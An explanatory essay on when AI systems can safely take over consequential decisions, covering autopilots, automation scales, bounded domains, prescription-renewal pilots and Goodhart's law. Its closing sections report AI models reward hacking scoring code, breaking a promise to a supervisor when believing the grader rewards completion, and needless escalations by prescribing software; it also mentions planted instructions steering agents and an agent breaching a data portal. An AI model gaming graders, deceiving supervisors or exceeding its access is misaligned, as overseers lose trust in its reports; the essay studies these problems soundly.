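# When AI systems can safely take over consequential decisions: bounded domains, measurable objectives and human override

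## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI system?

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make choices that people would otherwise make. Much of it is routine. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016), Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems at New York University, observed that firms had already handed most high-frequency trading and online advertising to software. More is at stake in consequential decisions, which materially affect someone's life, health, money, liberty or rights. Three conditions often come up in discussions of when a machine can safely take over such decisions. The system should work in a bounded domain, a stated set of situations, inputs and permitted actions outside which it must not decide. Its objective, the purpose of the decision, should be measurable. And a human should hold an override, the power to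 replace, block or reverse a particular decision.

The terms for handing decisions to machines are older than current AI. *Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2021), a study of AI in finance, similarly defines AI as a computer algorithm that makes decisions humans would otherwise take. Neither definition requires the system to learn from data, so both cover the aircraft autopilot, which people have trusted with their lives for decades. The autopilot also meets all three conditions, since it works in a bounded domain, has measurable objectives and lets pilots override it.

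### The autopilot

Lawrence Sperry invented the first autopilot in 1912. Hirschman (2022), in *Autopilot*, compares its original purpose to that of cruise control in a car, because it spared the pilot the tiring chore of holding heading and altitude for hours. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter written mostly for pilots of light aircraft, describes how a modern autopilot turns an aircraft to a new heading. To fly due west, the pilot selects a heading of 270 degrees with a knob and engages the heading mode. The autopilot reads the present heading and bank angle from its sensors, computes which way to turn and how steeply (usually at 30 degrees of bank or less), and sends commands to servos, the motors that move the control surfaces. As the aircraft turns, the autopilot repeats these steps with new sensor readings and a smaller heading difference to correct.

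This is a control loop, which senses, compares the reading with a target, acts, and senses again. If *r* is the selected heading and *y* the measured one, the error is *e* = *r* − *y*, and the autopilot moves the controls to bring *e* to zero and keep it there. *Autopilot*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, describes the same closed-loop feedback for altitude, airspeed and attitude.

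An airliner's autopilot has a deliberately narrow task. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), written for manufacturers, treats the system as an aid to basic control and short-term guidance of the aeroplane, and excludes flight planning. It also sets separate performance standards for normal, rare normal and non-normal conditions; rare normal includes icing from unusually large supercooled drops. The certificate and flight manual set other limits. Autopilots have a minimum height above the ground for use, and many manuals discourage or forbid using altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence.

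Instruments continuously measure heading, altitude and vertical speed, so the autopilot always has a current measure of its error. The passengers' objective is to arrive unhurt, and these numbers are proxies for it, meaning quantities that the system measures and optimises in place of the objective. In a light aircraft, an autopilot can pursue its targets and still endanger the passengers. The FAA warns that in heading mode it will fly the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot selects a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the autopilot raises the nose until the wing stalls. Airliner rules address part of this problem by requiring protection against unsafe speeds. The pilot handles the rest by choosing the targets and changing them when they stop serving the flight.

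*Flight guidance system*, the US regulation on airliner autopilots in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires a quick disengagement control on both control wheels, within easy reach of each pilot. Disengagement must trigger a distinct light and sound so that nobody wrongly believes the autopilot is still flying. Under normal conditions, the handover may cause no more than a "minor transient", a disturbance that pilots can handle well within their abilities. Disengaging a system in this sense means removing its control entirely. The fallback, a safe state or substitute procedure, then takes over, which here means a pilot flies by hand.

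Overriding an autopilot is dangerous when it stays engaged. AINonline's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes an incident in which a manual input with the autopilot connected caused a 2.3-g pitch upset and several further oscillations, injuring four people in the cabin. Crews learn that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time, yet the pilots had grabbed the controls in every case that the accident investigators and human-factors researchers studied. An autopilot holding altitude corrects for a pilot's push on the controls as it would for any other disturbance, trimming the aircraft against the push. The rule as revised in 2006 therefore requires that the autopilot create no potential hazard when the crew forces the controls. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown. An autopilot disengages at once when the pilot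 presses the disengage button, but it can counteract other attempts to correct it, even though it has no motives.

### Stages and levels

A decision usually involves several steps, and a designer can automate any of them and leave the others to a person. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, uses a simplified model with four phases: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In many cockpits, a component called the flight director gathers the sensor data, computes the pitch and roll needed to follow the selected path, and displays them as bars on the pilot's instruments. The pilot can then engage the autopilot to do the steering or steer to the bars by hand, in which case the machine has still done most of the deciding.

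The FAA lists blindly following those bars among pilots' common errors. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It matters well beyond aviation, because many organisations describe a system as merely advisory if a person takes the last step. Whether that person decides anything depends on what they check and what information they have besides the machine's suggestion.

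The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The version that Cummings reproduces has ten levels, which the table condenses.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole decision and action |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or a single suggestion | Choosing and acting |
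| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited time | A veto within that time |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the human always, on request, or at its own discretion | Finding out afterwards, if at all |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

For consequential decisions, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, the system waits for approval from a reviewer, the person who checks its decisions and may override them. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the reviewer vetoes the decision, so if the reviewer falls asleep, every decision goes through. From level 7 upwards, nobody reviews decisions before the system acts, and any correction has to come afterwards.

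Requiring human approval is not always safer, though. A car that waits for the driver's consent before an emergency stop will hit the obstacle, and Cummings cites evidence that radar-equipped cars brake much more effectively than people do. A right to veto can also be meaningless if the system acts too fast for anyone to use it. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), a set of interviews for the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people are too slow to intervene in events such as algorithmic trades. A system that allows only a few milliseconds for a veto is effectively operating at level 7.

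Newer scales adapt the idea to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with many steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales that grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses their scale to sort agents by risk, summarises its five positions. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user moves from an operator who directs every action to a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver whom it asks only in specified risky situations, and an observer who can only watch. The approver's position relies on escalation, in which the system passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent should detect which actions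 are consequential enough to need approval if the user has not specified them. This problem does not arise with an autopilot, because its designers set its modes and limits in advance.

These scales describe who does what, but they are much weaker at predicting how well people and machines will perform together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels, intended to keep operators involved, in a simulated control task and found that the effects depended on which part of the task the machine took over. Jamieson and Skraaning compared such models with behaviour in realistic simulators, and they agree with a fellow researcher that predictions differ from real-life observations frustratingly often. A label such as "level 5" is therefore a starting point for testing a new system.

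### Which decisions suit a machine

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed, points out that people in a sense delegate every decision a machine makes, since people built it. He thinks it matters that they chose which decisions to delegate. The person controlling a walking robot does not pick the angle of each joint, because they have decided to let the robot place its own feet as long as it obeys higher-level commands. Greene's worry begins with flexible systems, where he asks, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem does not need to add that the employee should obey the law and not spend the company's whole budget, because the employee already shares those assumptions.

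Daníelsson and colleagues write that AI does best in a decision problem with a single agent, known and unchanging objectives and rules, and a predetermined, bounded set of actions, and that it does worse the further a task departs from these conditions. With a single agent, nobody else is studying the system and adapting to it. Fixed objectives and rules keep past experience relevant to the next case. A bounded set of actions lets designers examine in advance everything the system could do. Holding an aircraft's heading comes very close to this ideal, because the air is turbulent but doesn't adapt to the system, and the servos can move only a few surfaces, within limits.

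In their own field, they think AI is well suited to day-to-day risk control in a bank, which involves many similar events and a written rulebook, but less suited to preventing financial crises. A typical OECD country suffers a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, each crisis differs from the last, and traders change their behaviour in response to what the regulator does.

The claim that AI performs poorly away from the ideal is partly out of date. Feng and colleagues' examples from 2025 include research and coding agents that plan and execute most of a task, with no fixed list of moves. A task's distance from the ideal is no longer good evidence that a system cannot do it, though it still suggests that people will struggle to check whether the system did it properly. For a consequential decision, that difficulty is nearly as serious as the system being unable to do the work.

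The ideal case also leaves out the consequences of a mistake, which Dhar includes by plotting decisions on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best available system performs. A coin toss sits at the far left, with long-term investing not far from it. Credit card fraud and spam are further right, and driving is near the right-hand end because its physics is well understood. The vertical axis is the cost per error. An upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, represents the idea that the more serious an error is, the more predictable the problem must be before a machine should handle it alone. Online advertising falls below the line, but diabetes prediction fell above it in 2016 because a missed case can end in the loss of a limb and the systems of the day still missed too many.

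Dhar expected these positions to change. Better data and algorithms move a problem to the right by making it more predictable. New regulation can move it up by making errors more costly, and limits on liability move it down. His placements are ten years old and some are surely out of date, but his reasoning does not depend on them. He was least comfortable with edge cases, situations new to the system, where its behaviour is uncertain and an error may be far worse than the average cost per error suggests.

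### The human baseline

The horizontal axis has a weakness, because it measures the machine against chance while the practical alternative is usually a person. The relevant comparison is with the human baseline, which is how well people make the same decisions without the system. In long-term investing, for example, Dhar says people typically do no better than random, so low predictability is hardly a reason to keep the decision in human hands. If a decision isn't automated because the machine sometimes errs, whoever decides instead will still make errors.

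Comparing expected costs connects the baseline to Dhar's frontier. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *h* the human's, *c* the cost of an error and *s* the saving per decision from automation. Handing over the decision lowers the expected cost when (*m* − *h*)*c* < *s*. If the machine errs less often than people, this holds however costly the errors are. If it errs more often, this holds only when an error costs less than *s*/(*m* − *h*). For example, if the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, people are wrong in 3%, and automation saves $2 per decision, an error must cost less than $100. Mail sorting might meet that condition, but diagnosing diabetes would not.

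The formula treats human and machine errors as equally harmful and independent, which they often are not. Daníelsson and colleagues expect AI in finance to converge on a few similar techniques that usually work well but share the same blind spots. When one model replaces a thousand loan officers, who would each make different mistakes, it can make the same mistake in every branch at once.

The human baseline also varies with the task, even within one cockpit. Cummings reports that automation easily outperforms people at keeping an aircraft on heading, altitude and speed, because people find it very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes and react with a lag of about half a second. When US Airways flight 1549 lost its engines in 2009, the captain judged that the Hudson River was a better choice than a nearby airport, while the flight control system computed the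 ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch. In the same year, ice on the speed sensors of Air France 447 gave its pilots false readings, which they lacked the experience to cope with, and the aircraft crashed. A fair test of a system therefore compares it with people on the same cases, including rare ones, and examines how people perform both with and without the system. It must also measure the skill of whoever takes over when the system stops. The FAA warns that pilots who rely on the autopilot forget to keep up their manual flying, so automation can erode the skill that made them a trusted fallback.

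A safe system must make fewer errors than the baseline, and people must be able to notice and undo the remaining errors in time. Under the airliner regulation, the autopilot may not put hazardous loads on the aeroplane or cause hazardous deviations from its path, even when it malfunctions. This requirement assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable period. Engineers can make that assumption because an instrument shows a wrong heading and the pilot can correct it by turning. People can also recover from a spam filter's mistakes by retrieving messages from the junk folder. But an amputation after a missed diagnosis cannot be undone, and a wrongly refused loan may never come to light, since nobody observes whether the applicant would have repaid.

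A decision handed to an AI system can also become harder to take back over time. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that people trust a system more as it performs well in minor functions, which makes them more willing to give it larger ones. If an AI system ran financial stability policy for years, the officials working with it would no longer understand its model of the financial system, and switching it off could cause disruption they could not foresee.

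## What makes a domain bounded?

A bounded domain needs separate limits on the situations a system may meet, the inputs it accepts and the actions it may take, because limiting one does not limit the others. For example, a chatbot with no connection to other software can only reply, but it accepts any sentence a user types. Whoever defines the limits must also provide a fallback that is safe wherever the system stops.

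### Automated vehicles

Car makers have a standard way to specify the first limit. SAE J3016, in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. These can include road type, area, speed, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic. A manufacturer might restrict a traffic-jam feature to motorways with clear lane markings, in dry weather and at low speed.

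The vehicle must then detect when it is about to leave this domain. This is easy for some limits. For example, a car can compare its position with a map to calculate that the motorway ends in two kilometres. Rain, fog and worn lane markings are harder to detect because the car must infer them from its sensors. Bad weather degrades those sensors, according to Burton and McDermid's *Closing the gaps* (2023), a report on the safety of automated driving, so the car may judge conditions least reliably in bad weather, when it most needs to judge them.

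What happens next depends on the SAE level of automation. At level 3, the system prompts a person in the vehicle to take over, and that person must stay ready to do so. At level 4, the vehicle brings itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and stopping. But a car that stops in a tunnel or at a junction creates a new hazard, and Waymo's driverless taxis obstructed traffic in this way during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

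A self-driving car can detect that it has left its operating domain only if someone has specified the limit it crossed. If nobody thought to exclude streets where a film crew has painted false lane markings, the car will keep driving there. The automotive safety standard ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a scenario that exposes a weakness in the system. Engineers search for these conditions and respond to each one by improving the design or narrowing the operating domain. They must then argue that the triggering conditions they have not found are unlikely enough to accept.

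Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set that number. They also think some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems, especially those arising from combinations of road and vehicle features. Because the system cannot detect what its own model leaves out, they want external checks and vehicles that can cope with unforeseen events. They note that some trains and factory machines can already be called fully autonomous, but that these work in fairly controlled surroundings. Fencing off a railway line also bounds a domain by simplifying the surroundings, which is often easier than describing them completely.

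### Data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient cooling settings for Google's data centres, and human operators applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly. A data centre is a much easier domain than a road because one company owns the building, the equipment and the sensors.

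Cooling Post, a trade publication, describes the control loop. Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The AI picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. The data centre's local control system verifies the actions before carrying them out.

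The local check is valuable because it does not depend on the neural networks. If they wrongly predict that an extreme setting will save energy, the local controller can still reject it for breaking the controller's own limits. Gasparik and colleagues also added a filter that discards actions in which the AI has low confidence, and they kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. ITOps Times reports eight safety mechanisms in total.

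Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then returns to the on-site rules that conventional plants use. This is close to an ideal fallback because the rules can fully replace the AI and nobody has to make a difficult decision in a hurry. However, a faulty sensor could mislead the AI and the local controller at once.

The system is now a standard example of industrial AI. Data Centre Magazine (2026) credits DeepMind's networks with cutting cooling energy by 40% across Google's data centres. That figure is evidence of how well the AI optimises its target, but the case for its safety depends on the checks and the rules behind them.

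### Prescription renewals in Utah

Prescribing for a patient has greater consequences than controlling a cooling plant, and a patient is harder to measure. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties had signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. The office can temporarily relax state rules for companies that want to test AI.

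The software may renew an existing prescription from a licensed provider for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries and excludes controlled substances. It includes drugs for serious conditions, such as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat. The list therefore limits which drugs the software can renew but doesn't ensure that every case is simple.

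A renewal goes through several checks:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a doctor.
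4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they fall outside the guidelines, conflict with each other or raise a safety concern, it escalates.

Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. The fallback is weakest at the second step, where a patient whose name or label the software cannot read receives only an email address for technical support. Stopping at the roadside usually makes a car safer, but stopping a renewal can leave a patient without tablets for high blood pressure.

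The agreement loosens human control in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system would move straight from level 5, where a human approves each action, to level 7, where a human is told afterwards. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a stricter first phase, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Reviewing each class separately would provide better evidence, since 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets are little evidence of how the software handles blood thinners.

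Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed ones, raising the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. The software escalated the remaining 28%, and physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious. These figures imply that about 9% of all requests went to a doctor needlessly, and that in about 2% the software recommended a renewal that neither physician endorsed.

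These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Only disputed cases received a second opinion, so the second opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician had authorised every renewal. In an earlier update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

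The sharpest dispute was about oversight. In an April letter to the office, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The office replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without it, the software depends heavily on what patients remember and choose to disclose. The memorandum weighs the advantages of the record against the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions, applying the human baseline to the software's inputs.

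A newer Utah pilot allows Nolla Health's system to write first prescriptions, which Doctronic's may not, but only for topical acne treatments and only for adults whose acne is not severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to select from preapproved treatment pathways. Its decisions are harder than those of Doctronic's system and include diagnosis, but Nolla compensates by limiting it to fewer possible actions, each with milder consequences if it is wrong.

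### Delegation envelopes

A list of drugs works when designers know every possible action beforehand. An AI agent with access to email, files and a company's purchasing system can combine its tools in more ways than anyone could list. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a delegation envelope, a region of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. To fall inside it, an action must be what the user asked for (meaning), rest on admissible and current sources (evidence), follow a permitted method (procedure), and lie within the agent's powers (authority).

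An agent often cannot be certain that an action passes, so the general definition uses a probability:

*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : Pr[*σ*(*a*) ∧ *ε*(*a*) ∧ *π*(*a*) ∧ *ι*(*a*)] ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*)) }

Here *A* is the set of available actions, and *σ*, *ε*, *π* and *ι* stand for passing the tests of meaning, evidence, procedure and authority. The probability takes into account the organisation's rules and what has happened so far. *R*(*a*) is the severity of action *a*, and *α* is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that an action passes each test, and the four tests are independent. The probability that it passes all four is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. That might be enough to reformat a document, but an organisation that demands 99% before a medical recommendation would require the agent to ask.

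Armesto and Kolb's example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may place a hold on a domestic fare in the same cabin if the price rises by no more than $200, since it can release the hold later. If the price rises by more, or the trip is international, it must escalate. It must get approval before buying the ticket.

Some actions should stay forbidden even if someone tells the agent to take them. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort an agent's actions into autonomous, advisory and prohibited tiers, and no instruction can lift a prohibition. In their example, an agent that helps prepare hospital discharges may, on its own, read a patient's chart and compare medication lists. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign the discharge order.

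Checking actions one at a time is not enough, because permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a test for the whole sequence, which covers the order of steps, accumulated risk and separation of duties. The Utah agreement has a similar rule. Each renewal may be reasonable, but a long series could keep a patient away from doctors for years, so the proposal caps the number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician.

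The definition is clearer than the method for applying it. Ordinary software can check whether a fare rose by more than $200, but whether the agent has understood the request is a matter of judgement. If the model itself estimates the probability that it has understood, the threshold is only as good as that estimate. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that the confidence current AI systems express is only weakly related to their reliability. Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed. They offer the envelope as a framework for future experiments and report no results of their own.

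### Can a general-purpose model be confined?

A general-purpose model can discuss almost any subject, so the limits have to come from the software around it. That software can limit the model's direct actions quite firmly. For example, if the program that carries out the model's requests has no access to the payment system, the model can't make a payment, however the request is worded. In Utah, outside testers who attacked the Doctronic system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office reports hard stops against the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. A user might still obtain a drug on the permitted list by lying about side effects, because a lie in fluent English looks like any other input.

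Of the three limits, the limit on inputs is the hardest to set when a system reads language. The designers of a cooling system know the range of every sensor, but nobody can list every sentence an agent may read. Dykstra notes that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer how it interprets a task, for example by planting instructions in a document it retrieves. An organisation can reduce this risk by accepting only structured forms or trusted sources, but doing so removes much of the reason for using a language model.

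An AI system's effects are also hard to contain once they pass through other people and systems. An agent allowed only to draft messages can still mislead the manager who sends them, and a trading system that stays within its position limits can still cause other traders to react. Permissions help only if every system the agent can reach enforces them. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026.

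A general-purpose model can therefore be confined to the extent that ordinary software can check each of its actions without relying on the model's description of them. A simpler system would be enough for many decisions. Arora and colleagues advise against using an agent where a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcome, or the agent's actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Burton and McDermid were similarly cautious in 2023, limiting their proposals to machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context.

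### What a tight boundary costs

When a case falls outside the boundary, either a person handles it or nobody does. Armesto and Kolb use "overclosure" for a boundary that is too narrow for the risk, as when an agent escalates a trivial action that it could easily reverse. A needless referral can mean a long wait in Utah, where all but five counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. Doctronic excluded all injectable drugs for safety, though its co-founder Matt Pavelle concedes that people could benefit from some of them, including diabetes medicines.

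TechTarget quotes the Utah office's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and that reducing it would eventually improve access. This seems right for a first phase, because a needless referral usually does less harm than a dangerous renewal, and designers can use escalated cases to find where the limit is too tight. This defence weakens the longer the pilot runs, because waiting burdens patients whether or not anyone records it.

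Widening the boundary requires evidence about the new cases, because the system has not been deciding them. A low error rate on cholesterol tablets is a poor guide to injectable drugs, where the system may make different kinds of errors.

A boundary can also preserve bad human practice in the cases it assigns to software, as well as in those it leaves to people, if the software must match human decisions. The Utah pilot benchmarks its software against physicians' decisions, yet Doctronic notes in its own proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction with the patient. If some of those renewals are careless, software that agrees with the doctors will repeat the carelessness, and software that asks more questions may look overly cautious. Agreement with doctors is a sensible safeguard for the first few hundred patients, but finding out whether the doctors were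 right requires tracking the patients' later health.

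## When is an objective measurable enough?

The doctors' agreement that Utah uses to judge its prescribing software is a proxy for patients' later health, and most automated decisions rely on a proxy of some kind. An objective is measurable enough to hand to a machine if it passes four tests:

1. Someone can observe the outcome, whichever way the decision goes.
2. The outcome arrives soon enough to correct the system before it does much harm.
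3. The proxy keeps following the objective under pressure, when the system or the people it judges try to raise the score.
4. The people affected agree on what the decision should achieve.

Holding an aircraft's heading passes all four tests. Data-centre cooling comes close, because meters record energy use within minutes and hardly anyone objects to using less. Consumer lending does much worse, because repayment takes years, the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, applicants learn what raises their score, and the lender and the applicant want different things.

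### Outcomes that come late or never

Suppose a lender decides 1,000 applications a month and defaults typically appear after two years. A fault in its scoring system will affect about 24,000 applications before the defaults reveal it. The lender could instead track missed payments in the first three months, but that is another proxy, and it excludes borrowers who start missing payments later.

Past decisions can prevent us from observing the true outcome in some cases, which researchers call the selective labels problem (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). If a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them default, it knows that 5% of approved applicants default, but not how many of the other 200 would have. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 4%, if all 200 would have repaid,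 to 24%, if none would have. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range.

The same gap appears in other fields. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that courts observe re-arrest only among defendants released before trial, and that child-welfare agencies observe foster care placement only in cases they chose to investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending showing that testing an algorithm on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair it would be for all applicants.

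Standard statistical corrections give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. They fail when past decision-makers refused everyone of a certain kind, because no observed case then resembles the missing ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses a partial remedy. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and what those defendants do after release is evidence about the strict judges' decisions. But the method provides little evidence about defendants whom every judge detains. A lender can go further by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses, but a court can hardly release a random sample of people it believes to be dangerous.

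A decision based on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. If software flags a patient as high-risk and the hospital then prevents the illness, the flag looks like a false alarm in the records. A system that learns from such records without accounting for the treatment may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can have a good record of tracking the objective and still fail the third test. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

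The regressional variant requires neither bad faith nor any change in the world. Let *G* be the true value of a case and *M* = *G* + *ξ* its score, where *ξ* is independent noise. Suppose that *G* and *ξ* are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and that one case scores 4. Since *G* and *ξ* have the same distribution, the score gives no reason to think that either contributed more than the other, so their expected values are equal. Those expected values must add up to 4, which means the expected true value is 2. When the variances differ, the formula is:

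E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*))

A very high score therefore usually reflects both merit and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure. It does limited harm here because the case with the highest score is still the best choice, and anyone who knows the variances can halve the scores before relying on them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says this variant seems the easiest to beat for that reason.

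The noise does more damage if it has a heavier tail than the true value, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. For example, a hospital might score 10,000 patients for need from 0 to 10, and a billing fault might add 100 points to ten records at random. If the hospital has room for 1,000 patients, the fault hardly matters, because 990 places still go to patients whose high scores are genuine. But if it has room for only ten, every place goes to a patient with a faulty record, and those patients are on average no needier than anyone else.

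Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the selected cases falls back to the average across all cases. If the error has a light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that with some heavy-tailed errors, a higher score among the top scores even goes with a lower true value. By their rule of thumb for such errors, if score and value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

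It is often unclear which kind of error a real system has. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found mostly light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, and that in practice the error is probably not independent of the true value.

In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and objective changes at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. A bounded domain protects against this by keeping the system within the range where people have checked the proxy.

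The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when someone raises the proxy without improving the objective, as when a teacher changes a pupil's grade. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to score answers by length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

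In the adversarial variant, someone with other goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the reward. A loan applicant does much the same by borrowing from a friend to raise a bank balance for a day.

### Systems trained on scores

The adversary can also be the AI system. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The grader is usually a program or another model, and its score is a proxy for what the developers want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the models in its experiments as too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, but said that later models might.

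The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers were exploiting bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the problems. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they had not misunderstood the request. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a METR experiment in which the rate of cheating stayed at 80% after METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt.

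These results show what models do, but not whether they are pursuing the grader's approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

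A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler case in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and it answered 4 because a stray note in the input suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones.

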